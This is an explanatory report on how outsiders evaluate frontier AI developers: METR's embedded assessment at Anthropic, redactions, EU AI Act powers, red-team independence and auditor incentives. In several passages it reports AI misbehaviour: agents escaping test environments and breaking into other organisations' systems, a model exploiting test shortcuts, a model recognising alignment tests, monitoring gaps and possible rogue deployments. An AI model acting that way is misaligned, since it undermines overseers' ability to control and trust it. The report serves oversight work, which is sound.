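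Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space, and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It gave up any veto over what METR publishes, though it had kept one for the document review by Jurkovic and colleagues published the same month. Anthropic can still require redactions in categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

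The categories of material Anthropic can redact include customer data, legally privileged material and information about the architecture of its models, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. A public objection from METR would make an unreasonable redaction embarrassing for Anthropic but wouldn't restore the removed material.

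Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is somewhat generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't remove its examiners or decide which of their findings their own agency may read. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, so it may intend to reduce some of these differences.

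Reviewers who work in the developer's office also need the skill to evaluate its systems. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said on the day of the announcement that reviewers need suitable expertise and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. She added that evaluators who test only the model may miss what the software around it contributes.

### METR's assessment of how far AI speeds up research

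METR's most detailed work inside Anthropic ran from 12 August, two months before the announcement, to 29 October. METR published it on 5 November 2026. METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI, which could leave everyone else less time to respond to each new model.

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project for eleven weeks and interviewed staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Donations fund METR, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the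 person's work.

METR's team saw training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models. METR had not asked to try those models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

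The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Method | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
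| The same index under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| An index that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |

The interval in the second row is too narrow for most purposes. It covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not in the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty varies. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR said most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

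Adding the scores of recent unreleased models, which required inside access, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models' scores make that explanation much harder to defend.

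The interviews were less conclusive. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR gave this estimate little weight. Even if it is right, a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run.

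METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If the contributions add up, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

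Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these judgements. The terms for this assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. METR reported that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say what kind of evidence was missing and whether its findings depended on it.

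METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions a bigger problem, because a second expert might have read the same evidence differently. A reader of the public version has a benchmark analysis that could support anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's statement that the rest of the evidence suggests about 2.

### One claim in three versions

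Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had the private version, and Brinsa traced the claim from the public version to the private one.

In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

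The public sentence was consistent with the company's central estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that the company considered a figure above 2 plausible. If the estimate was 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, and errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be 46 percent. Anthropic leaned towards a lower figure, so it presumably put the chance lower than that, but it called a figure above 2 "plausible", so the chance it had in mind was probably not negligible.

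The difference matters because a developer's safety policy may require it to act when a model crosses a threshold. Since its previous risk report, Anthropic had updated its threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its larger assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't speaking for it, wrote after reading the larger assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy.

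"Not yet by a factor of 2" gives an upper limit without an estimate. Even an overseer with only the public report could have asked for the estimate, its range, and the chance that the limit is wrong.

### What a developer can refuse

METR got far more access from Anthropic than most evaluators have ever had from a frontier developer, and Anthropic deserves credit for inviting it in. But Anthropic could decline individual requests. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to be careful about what it criticises.

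Within a month, on 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment and asked for the unredacted text. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. She said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. She called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

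Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said this did not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument. White explains in his letter why Anthropic doesn't want its rivals to read the material, but not why MPs shouldn't see it in confidence. Anthropic might reply that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, or that a committee of politicians has no staff who could interpret training metrics. The committee could easily meet the second objection by appointing a specialist to read the material on its behalf.

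Byrne's reply is only a request, which Anthropic can refuse. Commons committees have a formal power to send for papers, but no simple way to punish a foreign company that ignores them. Mowshowitz, who thought the redactions were worth accepting to get the assessment at all, wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would be harder for Anthropic to ignore, because it is an American company and people who defy a congressional subpoena can face prosecution.

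### What the European Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to judge whether it is complying. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk from one of the most capable models, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can demand access through the programming interface or by deeper technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

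Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a provider that refuses or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can go on to restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

The Act protects trade secrets by requiring officials to keep them confidential. Commercial sensitivity does not entitle a company to withhold a document from the Commission. If METR's unredacted text is relevant to whether Anthropic has properly assessed its models' risks, the Commission could probably require Anthropic to produce it.

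The Commission has only begun to use these powers. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the Commission's powers. If they are right, the Commission could have weak powers over models still in the laboratory, where the incidents happened, despite its strong powers over models on the market.

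A regulator with the power to demand documents also needs people to read them. METR needed more than six person-months, with helpful staff nearby, to reach an estimate it called highly uncertain. A regulator that receives the same files by post from an uncooperative company would probably need longer.

### What compulsory access revealed about antidepressants

The best measurement of what compulsory access can reveal comes from medicine. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about its trials beforehand, including which result will count as success, and must then submit the data however the trials turn out. Medical journals don't have this power over the company.

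For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of twelve antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the journals.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Never published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
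| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48, or 94 percent, appeared to show that the drug worked. The FDA had counted 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51 percent. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published record made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were.

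The drugs still beat the placebo in the full data, but without the missing trials, doctors couldn't see how modest the benefit was, which matters when they weigh it against side effects. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the bad results or the journals had rejected them.

The follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) covered 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, with 13,747 patients. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive. Journals accurately reported all 15 of those and 7 of the other 15. For older antidepressants, journals had accurately reported only about one in ten unsuccessful trials. The exaggeration of the average benefit fell from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones.

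In 2007, between the two groups of drugs, Congress required companies to register most trials publicly and post their results. Leading journals had also begun to refuse unregistered trials. These rules are a natural explanation for the improvement, but comparing older and newer drugs can't establish the cause. Even after these changes, more than half of the unsuccessful trials were either missing from the journals or reported as successes.

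Doctors were misinformed even though the FDA had the full results. A law that lets a regulator see everything improves that regulator's decisions, but it does little for a buyer in another country, or for a legislature trying to judge whether the regulator is doing its job, unless somebody also publishes the results.

The comparison was possible only because the FDA knew which trials existed. Nobody keeps an equivalent list of the safety tests that AI developers run, so an overseer with a legal right to documents may not know which ones to request. The overseer should first demand a list of every test the developer has started on the model, including those it abandoned. A pharmacy chain with no legal powers could ask for the same list before it signs a contract, while the developer still wants the sale.

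### Trade secrets, security and the case for publishing

Developers have real secrets to protect. Bucknall and colleagues note that an advanced model can cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so a thief who copied its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would get that work for nothing. Details of the safeguards could help people get round them. Methods are also valuable, since researchers have estimated that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor that learned a year's worth of improvements could reach the same performance with about 35 percent of the computing power it would otherwise need.

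Anthropic's reasons for the redactions are only partly commercial. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and giving every other developer faster methods would speed it up. But Chan and Huamani report that when METR published, Anthropic was also preparing what could be the largest stock market flotation ever. The redactions serve both purposes, and an outsider can't tell which mattered more.

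The fullest argument on the other side is Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about outsiders "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

Her reasons for publication are practical. Companies find it hard to share details with competitors in private, so they learn about one another's safety methods mainly from published papers and reports. Scientists who don't work for a developer have less to gain from speed, but they can't contribute to safety standards without seeing the evidence. Publication also exposes bad evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was thorough or lenient, and a company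 could choose the most lenient evaluator.

Cotra concedes that evaluators have limited time and will have to accept some redactions. Her example is METR's report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR described its methods but did not release its prompts or code, and she still thought a careful reader could judge the evidence about as well as she could. METR's assessment of Anthropic falls short of that standard, and METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

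Her case is strongest for evidence about safeguards. If a developer finds that its monitoring misses a certain kind of misbehaviour, other developers need to know, and the information gives them little commercial advantage once the flaw is fixed. Her case is weaker for evidence about the pace of research, because figures on how fast a company is moving may also help its rivals work out which research to pursue. But a company can often reveal the size of a gain without revealing how it achieved it. Anthropic could have published its central estimate of just under two in August without disclosing any training methods.

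These considerations don't justify keeping the evidence from an overseer that can protect it. Showing it to a few named readers in a secure room carries some risk of a leak, but much less than publishing it, and the overseer is the one that has to make the decision. An overseer that can't get access itself might ask the developer to let a second evaluator, chosen by the overseer, read the same unredacted evidence as METR and write down an estimate before seeing METR's. If the second evaluator estimated 1.3 times, the overseer would know how much METR's estimate of "about twice" had depended on who read the evidence.

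## Commissioning an independent red team

An independent red team tests or attacks the system itself, looking for failures that its builders missed, so it produces evidence the developer did not choose. A second evaluator can correct the first one's judgement, but both evaluators are reading evidence that the developer produced.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of work that outsiders do. They can confirm the developer's evidence by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, or they can test the model with their own methods. Repeating a test can expose a marking error or a score that depends on the exact wording of a question, but not a danger that the developer never tested for.

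Suppose 1 percent of the pharmacy's customer conversations are about obscure drugs, and the model writes a dangerous dose in a tenth of those and in no others. Its overall rate is then one in 1,000, exactly the limit in the developer's safety case. Thirty conversations picked at random have only a 3 percent chance of including a dangerous dose. A pharmacist who distrusts the table of approved doses and asks thirty questions about obscure drugs has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^30).

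The pharmacist's result would be weak evidence of how often ordinary customers are in danger, since most of them ask about common drugs. A red team can show that a failure exists and help the developer reproduce it. The overseer needs other evidence, such as records of real conversations, to estimate how often it will happen.

### Seven parts of independence

Outside evaluators usually call themselves independent, which could mean several things. An overseer can learn more by checking seven details separately: who picks the targets, how long the testers have, which version they test, who pays them or owns part of them, whom they know, what they may publish, and who can end the arrangement. Most of the answers should be in the contract.

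If the developer chooses what a red team tests, it can keep the team away from weak points without hiding anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, decides for itself which risks to test. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI also writes its methods and a draft of its report before it receives a model. The draft sets out which kinds of claims the results could support, so the testers can't easily switch to a more convenient question afterwards.

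Extra days help little if the testers get the wrong version or get it too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, because it tests models for scheming and wants to do more of its work inside developers. But it is right that testing a finished model can't prevent harm done earlier in development.

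Evaluators have written more rules about money than about any other part of the arrangement. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups, set out several in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It says that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that evaluators should refuse any reward that depends on their findings.

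A competitor's small stake in an assessor could still create a conflict of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an outside assessor in November 2026. It is unclear from the announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But if Anthropic still owns shares, it would profit from Goodfire's success while Goodfire was judging Anthropic's main rival.

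Personal ties are harder to write rules for. The checklist in AEF-1, the Forum's independence standard from December 2025, includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. As Bak-Coleman points out, someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. One contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had recently left OpenAI, one of the four companies it covers, and the report's checklist did not show this. The journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. An overseer could copy that rule and add a question about job offers.

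The last two parts determine what happens to unfavorable findings. A developer that can veto a report can suppress its findings, and one that can end the arrangement at any time may stop the testers before they find anything. For a buyer or regulator, a guarantee of receiving the testers' full report may be more useful than a right to publish, because the developer will fight harder over publication. The public still needs some published findings to judge the overseer.

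### Three arrangements compared

The grades in this table are rough. "Strong" means that developers had little influence over that part of the arrangement, and "weak" means that they had a lot. For personal ties, the grade reflects how separate the testers were from the industry.

| Part | Testers engaged by OpenAI (terms of November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | METR's Frontier Risk Report |
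|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Mixed: OpenAI coordinates the risk areas, and testers use their own methods | Strong: the institute chooses | Strong: METR framed the question and wrote the assessment |
| Time | Weak: the published terms promise no minimum | Mixed: days to several weeks, but release dates limit it | Mixed: a one-month window, not tied to any release |
| Version | Mixed: early versions, some with fewer safeguards, where OpenAI thinks a test needs them | Mixed: the institute asks for a version that doesn't refuse, but the developer decides | Strong: each company's most capable internal model, with its raw reasoning |
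| Money and equity | Mixed: OpenAI offers payment to all testers, never tied to results | Strong: taxpayers fund it | Mixed: METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models |
| Personal ties | Unclear: the published terms set no rule | Mixed: several leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind | Weak: some staff have close friends at the companies |
| Right to publish | Weak: OpenAI must approve publications in writing | Mixed: the institute publishes results but protects commercial and security secrets | Mixed: companies had no veto but could redact non-public facts |
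| Who can end it | Weak: OpenAI controls access | Mixed: a developer can withhold an unreleased model but can't stop tests of a public one | Weak: any company could leave silently |

No overseer commissioned OpenAI's tests or METR's report, and the last row reflects this. A regulator with legal powers, or a buyer with a large enough contract, could insist on a better answer in that row.

### What OpenAI's testers found

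OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside groups tested GPT-5 for abilities such as hacking, planning laboratory work and escaping oversight. The groups testing hacking and biology abilities used versions with and without safeguards, and several other groups could read the model's reasoning.

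The clearest case of outsiders improving OpenAI's own work involved gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI had retrained copies to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with them. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method and pointed out gaps that could have affected the release decision, and OpenAI changed its final procedure. The assessors did not repeat the experiments, which needed equipment and skills that few people outside the large developers have. OpenAI also published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations, so readers can judge those reasons themselves.

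Careful outsiders can also correct a result that is too alarming. METR estimates how long a task a model can usually complete, measured by the time a person would need. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.4 at first seemed to manage tasks of about 13 hours. METR's staff then examined the successful attempts and found that in some of them the model had exploited shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

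Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might block its release or lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was in an alignment test in 52 percent of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples. The results are less reassuring with the reasoning included than the scores alone would suggest, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

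Outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of work reported in October 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

All these findings are public, but OpenAI's standard terms gave it a say in whether they could be published. Contract excerpts released by OpenAI require testers to get its written approval before publishing any research. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check is the worrying one, because a developer can usually point to the line that reveals a secret, but it could easily come to treat an interpretation it dislikes as inaccurate. A safer clause would let the developer attach a reply but not change the testers' text.

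OpenAI announced a closer form of assessment in November 2026, with four outside groups working inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Transluce, one of the groups, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can't publish results about internal-only models, though OpenAI's board committee on safety will receive its full findings. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's part of the pilot, possibly leaving it unable to reach a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If a developer's restrictions make a result inconclusive, that should count against the developer.

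### Government institutes

The UK institute began testing in 2023 and set up a joint testing arrangement with its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI works with both. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), both institutes also belong to a ten-member network that includes Japan, Kenya and the European Union and that completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026.

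In its early account, AISI describes three levels of effort:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. They cover many risks, but the institute has low confidence that they bring out a model's full ability.
- Standard tests take one to two weeks and add manual work, including some attacks by experts.
- The most intensive tests take several weeks. They may include studies of whether people do a task better with the model than without it.

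A worrying result at one level leads to more intensive work at the next. The institute acknowledges that if the quick tests wrongly suggest a model is harmless, nobody will run the slower ones that might have corrected the mistake.

The institute wants a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the ability to switch off safeguards and retrain the model, regular conversations with the engineers who know it best, and the developer's own test results. It has to ask for these because it tests unreleased models only with the developers' agreement. Unlike a private evaluator, it can use government knowledge about real threats, including secret intelligence, to decide what to test.

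Its experts have found serious problems. When they tested GPT-5.5, they found a weakness in the safeguards against cyber misuse that affected the whole range of malicious requests OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI reported this in its May 2026 guide for evaluators but did not say there whether its own staff had already found the weakness.

The institute does not certify models as safe, because it considers the science too young. A minister or buyer who hears that "the government tested it" should ask what the institute tested and for how long.

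### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR investigated whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published it in May.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how staff used and monitored such models. METR combined this with its own tests, company documents and an earlier red-team exercise that an Anthropic employee had started. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

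METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents did not have the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to stop it, but METR expected this to change substantially within months. None of the four developers could have reached the same conclusion about the others, because competitors don't give one another access to their unreleased models.

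The terms were better than in METR's earlier work, since no company could veto the report. But any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked what METR was finding and left. If the riskiest companies are the most likely to leave, such a report will make the industry look safer than it is.

METR stands by its conclusions but says that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It challenged redactions only when they seemed important enough, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which makes the report less useful to a buyer choosing between them.

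### Whether METR is too close to Anthropic

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that companies give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access, and compared the evaluators to bank supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR could not do that job because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

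METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges also criticises METR's policy of refusing cash but accepting free use of models, because that access could be worth millions of dollars.

The funding is more complicated. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR split off from, and later funded a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects this money was always meant for METR, but admits there is no proof.

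METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom test models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic could also ask METR to leave if it became a nuisance.

Gyges is right about authority, and METR has never claimed to have much. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and that it had not meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight. A red team can find a flaw without authority, but the overseer needs authority to make the developer respond. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is mistaken because it gives both jobs to one organisation.

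METR's size limits how much it can watch, but a small team can still test a particular claim. A team of two found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. Gyges goes too far in saying that METR could not even record what Anthropic is doing, because METR has already recorded several things that Anthropic had not made public.

The most serious charge against METR is that it is too close to Anthropic. METR has reached some harsh verdicts, including the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic could have vetoed but did not. That is evidence against simple favouritism, but readers see only what METR published, and METR has said that it sometimes held back. An overseer could reasonably give more weight to METR's warnings about Anthropic than to its reassurances, because friendship and funding would tend to push it towards reassurance.

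Other critics, who think effective altruism exaggerates the danger of AI, would distrust METR's warnings instead. Effective altruism is a charitable movement whose donors have spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes, and Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to it.

A second team could help with both suspicions, but only if its connections and funders differ from the first team's. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found the same people recurring on the boards of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member groups, and traced funding for many of the groups to the same charitable sources. Two teams from that network might share a blind spot. An overseer could pair one of them with a university department or a security firm that has never worked on AI safety, though the newcomers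 would take longer to learn the system.

### When a red team finds nothing

A finding of "no serious flaws" is hard to interpret without knowing how likely the team was to find one if there was one. Suppose the pharmacy chain thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its chatbot has a serious flaw. If it does, a good team has a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw each day, and a weak team has a 1 percent chance.

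If *d* is the team's chance of finding the flaw by the end of the job, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flaw remains after the team has found nothing:

P(flaw | nothing found) = 0.2 × (1 − *d*) ÷ [0.2 × (1 − *d*) + 0.8]

| Team | Days | Chance of finding a flaw that exists (*d*) | Chance of a flaw if the team finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5 | 41% | 12.9% |
| Good | 30 | 96% | 1.0% |
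| Weak | 30 | 26% | 15.6% |

All three teams could truthfully write the same sentence. It would be strong evidence of safety if it followed thirty days of good work, but the chain would learn less from thirty days of weak work than from a week with the good team.

An overseer should insist on knowing how many people, days and attempts the red team used, and how much computing, since all of these are easy to report. The computing budget can change the result considerably. OpenAI reports that in one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks, raising a model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) improved its performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget AISI tried. A team that stopped at 10 million tokens would have described a noticeably weaker attacker, and a criminal with more money could use more than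 100 million.

Good testers say when their tests haven't reached the limit of a model's abilities. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested. METR concluded that it couldn't set an upper bound with those tasks and would have to develop harder ones. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic.

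The detection rate is harder to know than the effort. The overseer can estimate it by planting flaws in a private copy of the system, as it would in a practice safety case. If the team finds seven out of ten, the best estimate is 70 percent, but with so few flaws the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. In the pharmacy's case, the chance of a remaining flaw could then be anywhere from 1.7 to 14 percent. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, because somebody had to think of them first.

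### Who has to prove what

Some critics think hiring testers is the wrong first step. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay on model evaluations, objects that some people working on evaluations seem to assume a model is safe unless evaluators find evidence of danger. It argues that companies should have to prove their models are safe.

The harsher form of the objection is that outsiders use public or donated money to test a private company's product, often in a hurry, and the company releases it anyway if they run out of time. The company says that outsiders have tested the model, although the testers say they can't certify that it is safe. Nobody has to show that the model is safe, and legislators may feel less need to pass a law requiring anyone to do so.

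This fairly describes California and New York, where a developer needs nobody's approval to release a model. But it doesn't show that testing caused the problem, since neither state would require proof of safety if METR closed. A law that did require proof would need people able to check it, and the EU's Code of Practice already relies on such people when it tells developers to bring in outside evaluators. It is hard to establish whether evaluators have made stricter laws more or less likely, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without them.

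An overseer can also hire a red team without accepting the assumption criticized in the essay. The developer first has to make a safety case that would justify release, and the red team then tries to refute it. The case fails if the team succeeds. If the team finds nothing, the developer still has to defend every step of its argument, and the overseer raises its confidence only as much as the team's detection rate justifies.

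The remaining disagreement is about what to do when proof is impossible. Cotra points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. A developer that had to prove its model safe against that risk might never release it. Some supporters of the objection would welcome that outcome. An overseer that would not welcome it has to decide how much risk to accept, and should do so before the red team starts.

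The pharmacy chain could work out in advance how much testing it needs. If it initially puts the chance of a serious flaw at 20 percent and will accept 2 percent, it needs a team with about a 92 percent chance of finding such a flaw if there is one. The good team has a 10 percent chance of finding it each day, so the chain would need to hire that team for 24 days. If the developer offers only ten, a clean report won't bring the chance of a serious flaw down to 2 percent.

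## Choosing and paying the auditor

When the pharmacy chain hires testers, it wants them to find the chatbot's flaws. The developer would rather they found none, and in most audits the developer does the hiring. Because it can drop auditors who cause trouble, auditors can see that favorable reports bring them more work, even if nobody offers a bribe.

The strongest evidence on how much this distorts audits, and on how to reduce the distortion, comes from factories in western India.

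### A randomised trial with polluting plants

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. The court that created the system had anticipated the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and the board could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports.

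The audit system didn't work, and the board, the plants and the auditors all said so. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant. Some auditors probably reported measurements they hadn't taken.

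The researchers and the board tried a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
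- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
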